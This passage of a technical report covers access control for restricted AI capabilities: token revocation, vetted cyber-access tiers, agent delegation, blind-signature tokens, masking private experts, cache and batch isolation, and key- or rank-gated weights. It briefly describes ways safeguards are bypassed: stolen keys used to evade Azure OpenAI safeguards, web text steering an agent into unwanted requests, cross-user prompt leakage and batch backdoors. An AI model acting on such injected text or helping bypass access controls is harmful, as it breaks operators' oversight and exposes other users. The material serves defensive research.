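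An intermediate option is to send every model server a list of revoked tokens. The list stays short because the server can drop each entry once its token would have expired anyway, and lookups are fast because they are local. A server that stops receiving updates should refuse restricted requests after a fixed time, perhaps a minute, but keep serving ordinary ones, so that an outage affects only the small group with special access.

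The policy decision needs a time limit as well. If the model server stores a decision for ten minutes to save lookups, Ana can keep using a capability for up to ten minutes after an administrator withdraws it, however short her token's lifetime is. An agent's session may last for hours, so a check at the start is not enough. Zheng and Yang's approach is to check the current policy and revocation status immediately before each action takes effect.

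Short-lived tokens also depend on a safe way to renew them. OAuth services often issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential used only to obtain new access tokens, which makes it valuable to a thief. The IETF guidance describes detecting theft by replacing the refresh token at every renewal. If Ana and a thief both use the same refresh token, the second to use it will present one that is no longer valid. The identity service can't determine which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current refresh token and Ana has to log in again.

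### Stolen keys and vetted users

Attackers steal credentials to use AI models. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had used API keys stolen from paying customers to reach its Azure OpenAI service and generate images that the service's safeguards were meant to prevent. The keys were genuine, so a check that only looked them up would have attributed the requests to the customers.

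Laboratories that offer restricted capabilities have responded to this risk by vetting people more carefully and requiring stronger credentials. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. The default model had standard safeguards. Vetted defenders received a version that refused fewer security tasks, such as analysing malware or checking that a fix had worked. A smaller group could use GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive. Its uses included penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's permission.

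From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to enable phishing-resistant login. These logins typically use a device that signs a challenge tied to the real site's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. An organisation could instead attest that its own login system had equivalent protection.

Anthropic began with a small group. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, as it recounts in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Its wider scheme now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out on 6 October:

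| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

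An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires evidence of relevant work, such as a recognised testing accreditation. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government.

Defense Access currently allows API keys only if they expire within seven days, so a stolen key could be useful for up to a week. From 15 December 2026 the tier will no longer allow static or long-lived keys, and Anthropic recommends that customers move to workload identity now. The rules for the two upper tiers are less clear. The application instructions ask organisations to attest that they replace API keys at least every seven days, whereas the setup instructions for Anthropic's developer console require them to turn API keys off.

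Approval alone doesn't usually give anyone in an organisation access. On the developer console, an administrator must also assign the tier to a workspace, which is a separate area with its own members. The default workspace isn't eligible. The user limit fails closed, so if an organisation exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. On Anthropic's Team plans, by contrast, access applies to every user, so one approval covers people whom the company may never have identified individually.

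The customer's administrators are therefore in the operator's TCB, since Ana's manager could add Ben to the wrong workspace. The operator also relies on the customer to attest to several of the required controls, such as background checks for the upper tiers. Anthropic separately reviews any service that an approved organisation wants to offer to its own clients, and does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model. Without these restrictions, an approved company could give restricted access to people nobody had vetted.

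Vetting also can't establish that a particular request is legitimate. A qualified tester could ask for help attacking a system whose owner hasn't given permission. OpenAI wrote in May that broader access would require more confidence about which systems users target and whether they are authorized to do the work. Both companies still block some activities for approved users.

### Agents acting for a user

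Ana may have an AI agent send requests for her. If she asks it to search the literature and summarise it, the agent calls the model many times and may start other agents to help. If she gives the agent her API key, which is the easiest arrangement, the service can't distinguish her requests from the agent's, and she can't stop the agent without replacing the key everywhere she uses it.

According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. The paper distinguishes four things that an agent's identity may mean: the model's weights, the agent's configuration (such as its system prompt and tools), the running process, and the authority delegated to the agent. Delegated authority matters most for access control, because two copies of the same agent can have identical weights and instructions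 while one works for Ana and the other for Ben.

A delegated token can name both Ana and the agent. The policy service should allow the agent to use only what Ana may use herself and has permitted it to use. If Ana has access to general help, restricted biology and restricted chemistry, she might give her agent access to only general help and restricted biology until five o'clock. If that agent starts another to format references, it should pass on only general help. Each delegation can remove permissions but not add them, so no chain of agents can have more authority than Ana had.

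Otsuka and colleagues report that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several. A service that receives a request from the reference-formatting agent may therefore be able to identify that agent but not verify that its authority came from Ana. Until there is such a standard, a cautious operator can limit restricted requests to agents that hold a token issued directly under Ana's login.

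The IETF guidance warns that if people and programs share one set of identifiers, a malicious program may be able to register under a person's identifier. A server that can't tell a program's token from a person's might then give the program that person's access.

Text on a web page may cause Ana's agent to request something she never wanted, and even if delegation works perfectly, the request will carry a valid token with her authority. Narrow permissions limit the damage. The service can also require Ana to confirm each restricted request, but someone who receives 200 confirmation prompts a day will probably stop reading them.

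### Proving entitlement without revealing identity

With all of these methods, the operator knows who asked each question. Some users have good reasons to object. For example, a company's questions about a disease may reveal which drug it is developing. An unlinkable token lets a user prove that they are entitled to a capability without letting the operator connect the request to their account.

One way to make such a token is a blind signature, which David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s. With the RSA signature scheme, the issuer publishes a number *n* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a secret exponent *d*. Ana chooses a random token *m* and a random blinding factor *r*. After logging in normally, she sends the issuer

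m′ = m · r^e mod n

and the issuer returns s′ = (m′)^d mod n. Dividing by *r*, modulo *n*, gives Ana s = m^d mod n, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.

A toy example has n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. Ana picks m = 9 and r = 2, so she sends 9 × 8 = 72, which is 17 modulo 55. The issuer computes 17^27 mod 55 = 8 and returns it. Ana divides by 2 to get 4. Later she sends the model server 9 and 4, and the server confirms that 4³ = 64, which is 9 modulo 55. The issuer's records contain only 17 and 8, and since Ana could have chosen other blinding factors, they don't reveal which token she received. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and process the token before signing it. Privacy Pass, an internet standard published in 2024, includes this kind of token.

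Because the issuer can't see what it is signing, it needs a different key for each capability. The server also has to keep a list of used tokens, or Ana could copy one and use it repeatedly. If there are several servers, they need to share this list, which brings back the load and outage problems of central checks.

Unlinkable tokens hide Ana only among the people who hold the same entitlement. If 25 people have access to a capability, the operator knows she is one of 25, and her network address or the wording of her question may identify her. Unlinkable tokens also make misuse harder to deal with. Ana could give her tokens to Ben, and if the operator finds a dangerous request, it can't tell whose access to withdraw. The operator could replace the signing key, which would cancel everyone's unused tokens, or issue only a few tokens at a time.

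Unlinkable tokens conflict with how laboratories currently supervise their most restricted capabilities. Anthropic generally requires participants in its programme to accept data retention so that it can monitor misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. Unlinkable tokens are better suited to capabilities where the operator needs to know that a user belongs to an eligible group, such as paying customers or adults, but does not need to investigate individuals afterwards.

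## How does an authorization decision control which parameters run?

By the time Ana's request reaches the model server, the policy service has decided what she may use. The server must then limit the computation accordingly. Huang and Singh built and tested one way to do this, published in August 2026. They added private experts to an existing mixture-of-experts model, and the decision attached to each request determines whether the router selects from the private experts or the original, public ones.

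### Masking before routing

Huang and Singh froze the trained model's weights so that later training could not change them, then added 16 private experts to each of two layers. At those layers, an authorized request uses only private experts, and an unauthorized request uses only public ones. The attention steps and all the other layers are the same for all requests.

The server represents the decision as a number τ, which is 1 only if the trusted metadata contains the Boolean *true* and 0 in every other case. Each expert *e* then receives a mask value:

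m_e = 0, if τ = 1 and *e* is private

m_e = 0, if τ = 0 and *e* is public

m_e = −∞, otherwise

The router gives each expert e a score z_e. The server adds the mask value m_e to each score before selecting the experts with the highest totals.

Suppose a layer has two public and two private experts, and the router selects one for each token. The table compares the mask with a weaker method that subtracts 0.5 from the private experts' scores when a request lacks authorization.

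| Expert | Router's score | Denied, penalty of 0.5 | Denied, mask | Allowed, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −∞ |
| Public 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −∞ |
| Private 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −∞ | 3.0 |
| Private 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −∞ | 0.5 |
| Selected | Private 1 | Private 1 | Public 1 | Private 1 |

Without a mask, Ben's token goes to the first private expert even with the penalty. A penalty of 1.5 would work for this token, but Ben writes the text that the scores depend on, and another prompt might produce a larger gap. No finite penalty is safe unless someone proves a limit on how large the gap can be. A mask of minus infinity needs no such proof, because no ordinary score can overcome it.

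The order of the steps matters too. If the server selected a private expert and then discarded its output, the expert would already have run, even though Ben's answer wouldn't depend on it.

The open pool must also contain at least as many experts as the router selects. If the router in the example selected three experts, a denied request would have only two with finite scores, and a typical sorting function would fill the third place with a private expert. The private expert's output would receive a weight of zero, but the server might still compute it. This problem doesn't arise in the study's models, which have far more public experts than they need for one token, but it could arise if an operator divided a model into many small pools.

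### The steps in serving a request

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The server verifies the signed manifests of the model and of the private checkpoint.
2. It reads the trusted metadata and produces one Boolean decision for each row of the batch. A row with invalid metadata gets a denial.
3. It rejects any KV cache whose policy tag or model fingerprint differs from the request's. The fingerprint is a hash that identifies the exact weights.
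4. At each layer with private experts, it masks the closed pool and then selects experts.
5. It records the layer, row, token, selected pool and policy decision.
6. Before the next sample, it clears the caches, the policy, the route counters and other leftover state.

Ana's and Ben's requests can therefore share a batch, with τ = 1 for her row and τ = 0 for his. Each row also has its own route counters, because a batch total could hide that a private expert ran for the wrong person.

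This is harder on commercial servers, which usually let requests join and leave a batch between forward passes, so the row that holds Ana's request now may hold Ben's a moment later. The mask has to move with the request, or Ben could get Ana's access. Clearing everything between requests, as in the sixth step, also suits an experiment better than a busy service, which would lose much of the benefit of caching. A busy service would have to rely on the tags in the third step instead.

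### Three separate claims

Huang and Singh distinguish three claims that an operator might make about such a system.

- **Non-participation.** If τ = 0, no private expert executes during the request. This is the security claim.
- **Training isolation.** Training the private experts leaves every public weight exactly as it was.
- **Usefulness.** On a declared set of tasks *D* with a scoring rule *S*, the private experts improve the average score. The gain is Δ_D = E[S(x, allowed) − S(x, public)], where *x* is a task from *D*.

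Training isolation means that the public weights are not updated while the private experts train. Their gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, can still be nonzero because the private experts receive their inputs from public layers. Huang and Singh kept the public weights out of the optimizer, the program that updates weights during training, and compared the public weights' fingerprints before and after training.

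None of the claims implies another. A private expert full of random numbers could meet the non-participation claim while being useless, and a very useful one might still run for Ben because of a programming error.

### Did the private experts stay off?

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the main test model, the private experts are in layers 46 and 47. Huang and Singh trained them on 8,524 examples of software tool use, about 16 million tokens, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds. All 32 private experts received updates in every run, and the public fingerprint never changed. To test the method on another model, they added 32 private experts to DeepSeek-V2-Lite and trained them once, on about 1.6 million tokens.

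The stress test of how the code reads authorization decisions also recorded which experts ran. It had 64 scenarios for the Qwen system, eight in each of eight families. The scenarios included malformed metadata, false claims of privilege, prompts that named private experts and tools, batches of eight rows that alternated between allowed and denied, access that changed from allowed to denied and back, and attempts to reuse an authorized cache without authorization. No private expert ran in any of the 96 denied events.

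Ninety-six successes are limited evidence by themselves, because even a random sample of that many attacks could miss a failure rate of about 3%. A better reason for confidence is that no prompt can change τ. The tests mainly help find mistakes in the code that carries τ from the metadata to the mask.

A log of routing decisions can also be wrong about what the machine did. To check it, Huang and Singh attached hooks, small functions that run whenever a given module does, to all 32 private experts. The hooks were separate from the logging code. They counted 931 calls, which processed 11,616 rows of input, exactly the number of private rows in the log. When denied requests ran by themselves, the hooks detected no calls. In a mixed batch, a private expert may legitimately run for Ana's row, so the auditor can't tell from the number of calls whether it also ran for Ben's and has to count rows.

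Huang and Singh acknowledge that this agreement is not a formal proof or a check of the GPU kernels. The hooks detect when the software calls a module, so they could miss a faulty kernel that reads private weights during some other call. Hooks would also be harder to use in a production engine that computes many experts in one combined GPU operation, because each expert may not have its own module.

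The same method showed that a more common design, a LoRA adapter behind a gate, still ran some of the adapter's weights on denied requests. Huang and Singh had trained the adapter for comparison, using the same data as for the private experts. It had 151,061,504 weights, only 1,024 more than the experts. After the main experiments, they added a gate that was supposed to switch the adapter off for denied requests, and hooked the adapter's 1,536 component matrices. Allowed requests produced 2,887,794 calls to these matrices, and denied requests produced 1,225, or about 0.04% as many.

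That is a small fraction, but the non-participation claim allows none. Restoring access reproduced the earlier allowed outputs byte for byte, so an operator who switched access off and on again and compared only those outputs would have concluded that the gate worked. The result shows that an operator should count executions instead of trusting an "off" setting. It doesn't show that adapters are inherently unsafe, because a different gate might reach zero, for example by removing the adapter from the model before a denied request runs.

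### Were the private experts useful?

The benefit depended on the test:

| Test | Model | Cases | Public model | Private experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks from the training source, ToolMind | Qwen | 100 | 56.0% | 61.0% | +5.0 |
| ToolFailBench, from another source | Qwen | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% | +21.3 |
| CCTU, sealed until the final run | Qwen | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% | −0.6 |
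| New tasks from ToolMind | DeepSeek | 100 | 9.0% | 36.0% | +27.0 |

The five-point gain is weak evidence because it comes from only five tasks that the private experts solved and the public model didn't, though there were no tasks that only the public model solved. The planned one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.031, but a two-sided test gives 0.0625. Huang and Singh estimated beforehand that their design could reliably detect a difference of about 18 points.

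The ToolFailBench result is stronger. Sixteen tasks improved and none got worse. When three other language models graded the answers with the source system hidden, the gain was 18.7 points. However, the LoRA adapter reached 70.7% on the same tasks, so most of the improvement probably comes from the training data rather than from putting the new weights in separate experts. Untrained private experts lowered performance to 46.7%.

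CCTU measures tool use under complicated constraints. Huang and Singh fixed the checkpoint, settings and statistics before they opened its 160 sealed cases, which they did only once. Three cases improved and four got worse, so the private experts gave no overall benefit on this benchmark. The access control did work, keeping those experts off throughout the denied run.

All these tests concern tool use, which few operators would restrict for safety reasons. They don't establish whether training could confine a hazardous skill to the experts in two layers. The public model may already have some of the skill, and the mask restricts only what the new experts add. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* instead describes training certain experts to hold a capability from the start, so that developers can remove it later.

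### Why did denied answers differ from public ones?

If a denied request runs only public weights, its output should match the original model's. The outputs were byte-identical on DeepSeek and in Qwen's CCTU run. But Qwen's answers differed in the other two tests, for 15 of 100 requests on ToolMind and 99 of 100 on ToolFailBench, even though the logs recorded no private expert running and the weights' fingerprints matched.

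The public answers in those two tests came from a separate, earlier run. Huang and Singh explain that separate runs in batches can introduce numerical or scheduling differences. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order may depend on the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the server selects, and the server then generates every later token from different text.

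Huang and Singh's DeepSeek tests offer some support for this explanation. An early check required identical scores for the whole vocabulary across batches of different shapes, and the model failed it. They recorded the failure and replaced the check with one that required identical scores only for batches of the same shape. For batches that mixed allowed and denied rows, the new check compared the routes and the most likely next token.

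The mismatch also affects the estimate of usefulness. On ToolFailBench, denied requests scored 54.7%, four points above the earlier public run. The private experts therefore gained 17.3 points over denied requests, which ran on the same software, but 21.3 points over the earlier public run. The lower estimate is probably fairer, although Huang and Singh had chosen the other comparison in advance and kept it as their main result.

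An operator can't test access control by checking whether two answers match. Answers may differ even when both come from public weights, and a private expert could run without changing which tokens the server selects.

### Gaps in the evidence

The study is a preprint by two researchers who designed both the defence and the attacks. Its private experts occupy only two layers of each model. They form a single pool, so the study doesn't cover a service with separate permissions for different subjects, such as biology and chemistry. It also doesn't cover distributed serving, although large services often spread a model's experts over many machines. Each machine that selects or runs experts would need the correct authorization decision for each row.

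Huang and Singh also didn't analyse side channels, which are indirect sources of information such as response times, memory use or the number of tokens each expert receives. According to *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026), someone with a record of which experts processed a text can recover much of the text. The study recommends treating such records as sensitive. It doesn't give a practical way to obtain them from outside a server, but an operator who keeps detailed route logs has already collected them, so the logs need about as much protection as the prompts.

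### Keeping caches apart

The KV cache can carry the private experts' work from one request to another. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the last two layers are 46 and 47, counting from zero. The private experts in layer 46 change the vectors that enter layer 47, so for the same text, only layer 47's keys and values differ between Ana and Ben. In principle, the server could share the earlier layers' results and separate only layer 47's. Huang and Singh instead reject the whole cache, which wastes some computation but is much easier to check. If the private experts were near the beginning of the model, almost the whole cache would depend on them anyway.

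The engine vLLM already has a suitable way to separate caches, which vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains. It divides the cache into blocks of tokens and looks up each block by a hash:

H_1 = hash(tokens in block 1, extra values)

H_2 = hash(H_1, tokens in block 2, extra values)

The extra values can include the name of a LoRA adapter and a salt, which is a value the request supplies. A salt in the first block changes H_1 and therefore every later hash, so two requests with different salts never share a block. An operator who adds private experts to vLLM could put the policy decision and the model fingerprint into this hash. Without that change, the engine would treat Ana's and Ben's blocks as interchangeable whenever their text matched.

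vLLM has used SHA-256 as its default hash function since version 0.11. It also offers faster functions that aren't cryptographically secure, but its documentation warns that two different blocks could then have the same hash and leak private information between customers. A service with restricted parameters has little reason to use the faster functions.

*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes an adapter that allows correct cache sharing because it takes effect only from a certain point in the text. The base model alone computes everything before that point, so requests with and without the adapter can reuse those earlier blocks. The modified engine includes the adapter's name only in the hashes of later blocks. Ordinary LoRA adapters may affect the text from its first token, so vLLM keeps their caches separate by default.

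For safe reuse, the computation must match, and *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) adds that the two requests must have permission to share. It also explains that the fingerprint belongs in the tag because some machines may still run the old checkpoint while an operator installs a new one. If both groups use a common cache, a request could combine results from two different models. An engine that separates its own cache correctly may also pass blocks to an external store that doesn't preserve the same distinctions.

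Cache separation has failed in practice. In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 companies that sell access to models (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). They detected caching at eight and found that seven of these shared a cache among all their customers. Differences in response time could then reveal that another customer had recently sent text with the same beginning. At least five companies made changes after being notified, so the count is no longer a guide to current services. Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user.

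Their tests were about privacy and didn't show that anyone could gain a restricted capability through a shared cache. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a failure closer to Ben's case. In all 200 trials, a customer with a valid key restored another customer's saved model state. The server checked that the key was valid but not that its holder was allowed to use that state. Checking ownership before each restoration would fix this.

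Somebody also has to decide which requests may share a cache. *CacheProbe* (2026) found that three providers kept the caches of different accounts apart when customers connected directly. When customers used the default credentials of OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, the tests found sharing between accounts at all three. The evidence was clear for Groq and Fireworks, but at OpenAI only 4.8% of requests showed sharing. A provider that receives many people's requests under one forwarding account may be unable to tell those people apart. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) therefore recommends a separate salt for each group that may share a cache, chosen by the part of the system that can identify the groups. In Ana's service this is the gateway, which should overwrite any salt that a user sends.

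Sources disagree about how much efficiency is lost when each user has a separate cache. Gu and colleagues expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users seldom send long prompts with the same beginning. *CachePrune* (2026) finds that full isolation removes most of the efficiency gain, and proposes sharing only the parts that contain nothing sensitive. The loss presumably depends on how much text users have in common, so a service with a long system prompt would lose more. Sharing caches within an authorization level is enough to keep restricted parameters from affecting Ben, but an operator that also promises that customers can't learn about one another's prompts needs a separate cache for each user.

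### Keeping rows of a batch apart

The mask prevents private experts from running on Ben's row, but Ana's row can still affect his if some operation combines them. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) searched 1,680 public model files for such operations and found that 269 leaked information between rows, apparently by accident, because of dynamic quantization.

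Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory. The dynamic version in these files finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides the range between them into 255 equal steps. If Ben's values lie between −1 and 1, each step is about 0.008. If Ana's request adds a row containing the value 9, the range becomes −1 to 9 and each step is about 0.039, so the server rounds Ben's numbers five times as coarsely.

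In a model with private experts, one of them could produce the value of 9. The route log would correctly show that no private expert ran for Ben, but his answer would depend slightly on what Ana's experts had computed. Huang and Singh used a 16-bit number format without this kind of quantization, but an operator who later compressed their model to save money could introduce the problem without changing the mask.

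The remedy is a program that analyses a model before deployment. It labels each user's input and follows the labels through every operation. If an output carries only its own user's label, no other user's input can have influenced it through the model's computation. Küchler and colleagues proved 361 of the files safe in this way, and even the largest took less than 30 minutes. The other 1,050 files received no verdict. The program needs a rule for every operation in the model, and each proof holds only for the input sizes checked. The analysis doesn't cover timing or the engine's handling of the KV cache.

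Some routers connect the rows of a batch by design. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that when each expert chooses a limited number of tokens from the whole batch, one user's prompt can leak to another user, although the demonstration gave the attacker unusual control over the batch. Tokens do not compete for places if the router chooses experts for each token separately and the experts can accept any number of tokens.

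A simpler precaution is to batch allowed and denied requests separately. Ana's values then can't affect Ben's, whatever operations the model contains, and the server can keep a single copy of the public weights. However, the batches are smaller and less efficient. If only a few customers have special access, their requests may also have to wait for enough others to form a batch, or run almost alone.

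## How do the trusted parts change with the method of restricting capabilities?

When an operator masks private experts, as Huang and Singh do, the restricted and public weights share a running server, so the limits on Ben depend on that server's routing code, cache and batching. Other methods rely less on the server and more on other things, such as the labels on the training data or a secret that Ana keeps.

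### Separate models and output filters

The simplest method is to train two models and put them on different servers. The developer uses data filtering to remove text about the restricted subject from the training data of Ben's model. Using separate servers takes the inference engine on Ben's server out of the TCB, but not the gateway or the installation process. If the operator guarantees that Ben can't get help with virology at all, and not only that certain weights won't run for him, the TCB also includes the people and programs that filtered the data. The main drawback is cost, since five combinations of capabilities require five training runs.

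With an output filter, the operator can serve Ana and Ben with the same model. A second program, often a trained classifier, checks each answer before the user sees it, and the operator can set it more strictly for Ben than for Ana. Like a trained refusal, the filter controls only what text comes out. Its reliability depends on how often the classifier misses answers that an attacker has deliberately disguised, and outsiders may have no way to learn that rate. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, notes that Anthropic hasn't published the accuracy of its classifier for malicious instructions in screenshots. In OpenAI's Guardrails framework, the developer of each application writes the rules, so the developer's code becomes part of the TCB.

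### Modules that an operator can leave out

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, approximate several filtered models with one training run. Researchers from AE Studio and Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add several small modules to each feed-forward layer of an ordinary transformer, one for each restricted subject. The layer then computes

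h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where m_i is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The model had about 800 million weights, and each subject's modules added 49 million.

No learned router chooses among the modules. The label on each batch of training text determines what runs and what the optimizer updates:

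- On general text, the core runs and updates. One time in five, a randomly chosen module also runs and updates, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates, but the shared weights update only half the time. The other modules neither run nor update.

Updating the shared weights half the time is a compromise, because in tests on a small model, more frequent updates improved performance on everything, including the subjects the model was supposed to do poorly on when their modules were off.

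The researchers trained that small model on children's stories, using four story topics as stand-ins for hazardous subjects. They scored it by "compute ratio", where 0.77 means the model predicts text on a topic as well as an ordinary model did after 77% of its training.

| Method | General text | Allowed topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
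| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

After GRAM removes the topic of aliens, the ratio is 0.77, close to the 0.78 of a model that never saw a story about them. Both ratios are this high because most of what a model needs to predict such a story is English and a general knowledge of stories. Unlearning, which modifies a finished model to make it forget, did worse. A little fine-tuning (further training on a small sample of the topic) almost completely reversed it.

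The researchers then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights on the four realistic subjects. GRAM stayed close to data filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects, but not on general text or on virology, which these models kept. The trend is encouraging, but each of the two largest sizes had only one run, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion was out of line with the rest, which the researchers attribute to their choice of settings. These scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with a dangerous task. The study also doesn't test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

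GRAM makes the labels part of what the operator has to trust, because virology text labelled as general text will train virology knowledge into the shared weights. But GRAM tolerated missing labels better than filtering did. When the researchers withheld half the labels, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. Their explanation is that once labelled text has made a module specialise, similar unlabelled text mostly changes that module too.

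If one server holds every module, the operator has to trust much the same code as with masked experts. If the operator keeps the virology module off Ben's server, that server's engine is no longer in the TCB for virology, as with separate models. A thief who copies that server's checkpoint doesn't get the module either, but could still try to teach the model virology. The fine-tuning test for the realistic subjects allowed about half a million tokens of text, and the researchers expect an attacker with much more text to succeed partly, even against a filtered model.

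Ana's server still needs its own copy of the shared weights, so the saving over separate models is mostly in training. One training run also gives the operator 16 combinations of four modules. In the test with all four switched on, the model kept its virology performance, whereas LoRA adapters trained on the same subjects interfered with one another. LoRA did about as well as GRAM when only one adapter was used at a time and the labels were complete.

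### Weights that need a secret key

A thief who copies all of GRAM's modules can use all of them. Tiered Language Models are meant to let a developer publish the restricted weights without making them usable. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a single set of weights that runs in two configurations. Anyone can run the public configuration, but the other requires a key, which is a list of swaps. A swap might exchange one neuron in layer 3 with one in layer 9, or an attention head in one layer with a head in another. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values, and the rearranged model computes something different.

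Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both configurations from the start. During pretraining on public text, the movable weights learn only from the keyed configuration, while the rest learn from both. The public configuration therefore comes to depend less on the movable weights. The developer then freezes everything else and trains the movable weights on private data, through the keyed configuration, to minimise

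L = L_private + β · KL(original public model ‖ current public model)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the public configuration's predictions drift from what they were, and β sets its strength.

With 650 million weights, the keyed configuration learned Spanish and the public one didn't. In a separate test with 180 million weights, the keyed configuration recalled all 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public one recalled none. El Feghali and colleagues used the biographies to test three attacks by someone who has the weights but not the full key:

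1. The attacker fine-tunes the public configuration on half the biographies. After 100 passes through that half, the model still recalled none of the others.
2. The attacker knows part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of it.
3. The attacker looks for unusually large or small weights. This partly revealed which weights the key moves (an F1 score of 54%, where 100% is perfect), but not where they go.

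The first result is little evidence about skills, because one invented biography contains no clues to another, whereas an attacker who fine-tunes a model on Spanish will teach it Spanish. The second test used random parts of the key, but a patient attacker might guide a search with a finer signal than accuracy. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such searches and have no cryptographic proof.

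If the scheme holds up, Ana can run the model on her own computer and no server has to enforce anything. The TCB then consists of whoever generates and distributes the key, everyone who holds it, and their machines. The guarantee also depends on nobody working out the key from the weights. A key for the 650-million-weight model is about 13 kilobytes, small enough to store securely but also to leak easily. An identity service can cancel Ana's token, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a leak would be permanent. Training fixes the swaps, so all users of a tier need the same key, and a leaked copy wouldn't show who leaked it.

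Keys can also work with ordinary server-side enforcement. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), a user's key is a special token, and a router on the server uses it to select a LoRA adapter. Only the router enforces access, so the operator has to trust it, and someone who stole the adapter files could presumably run them without the key.

A tiered model can have several keys, but each tier includes everything in the tiers below it. The model therefore can't give one user biology without chemistry and another user chemistry without biology.

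### Many profiles in one set of weights

Rank gating is more flexible. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with a product of two matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses only the first *g* components:

W(g) = b_1a_1 + b_2a_2 + … + b_ga_g

Here b_i is a column of *B* and a_i is a row of *A*. A lower *g* limits what the layer can compute, and the highest setting restores the full model. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to work at many ranks. Their design has a monitor that collects signals about the request, an allocator that chooses *g*, and an enforcer that applies it.

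All three parts can be in the TCB, and the allocator needs particular care. Some of the allocators that Rauba and colleagues tested raise the rank when the model is uncertain, so that easy requests get no more than they need. If Ben were an attacker, he could raise his own rank by asking a harder question, so the policy service would have to set a maximum rank. Mixed batches are another risk, since a server might compute every component for both rows and only then discard the ones Ben may not use.

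*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, September 2026) extended rank gating to many users with different restrictions. Each user gets a profile, a list of ranks for different parts of the model. The main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 adjustable matrices with ten settings each.

In a smaller example with three matrices of rank up to 4, the profile (2, 4, 4) restricts biology and (4, 4, 1) restricts chemistry. A user under both restrictions gets the lower number in each position, (2, 4, 1), which is called the meet. The higher number in each position gives the join, here (4, 4, 4), which is the full model. Any two profiles have a meet and a join, so the profiles form a lattice.

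The join matters when users collude. If Ana has the chemistry restriction and Ben has the biology restriction, they can send each question to whichever of them can get an answer. They never run the join, because each sees only outputs. Vanagas and colleagues prove that Ana and Ben together do at least as well on any subject as the better of the two does alone. They test the join because it is the smallest configuration that includes everything either user has.

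No server setting can stop Ana from sending Ben an answer she was entitled to receive, but the operator can do more about a subject that both are denied. Suppose Ana has the chemistry profile (4, 4, 1), and a separate search for a profile that restricts both subjects gives Ben (2, 1, 4). Each profile restricts chemistry by itself, but their join is the full model. If the operator instead gives Ben the meet (2, 4, 1), its join with Ana's profile is (4, 4, 1), which still restricts chemistry.

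The measured effects were much smaller than the example suggests. On multiple-choice questions that the search for profiles hadn't used, the full model answered about 65% correctly in biology and 48% in chemistry, where guessing would give 25%. The table shows how many percentage points each configuration lost. The last column shows each configuration's perplexity relative to the full model's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

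| Configuration | Biology | Chemistry | Unrelated subjects | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology profile | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 1.09 |
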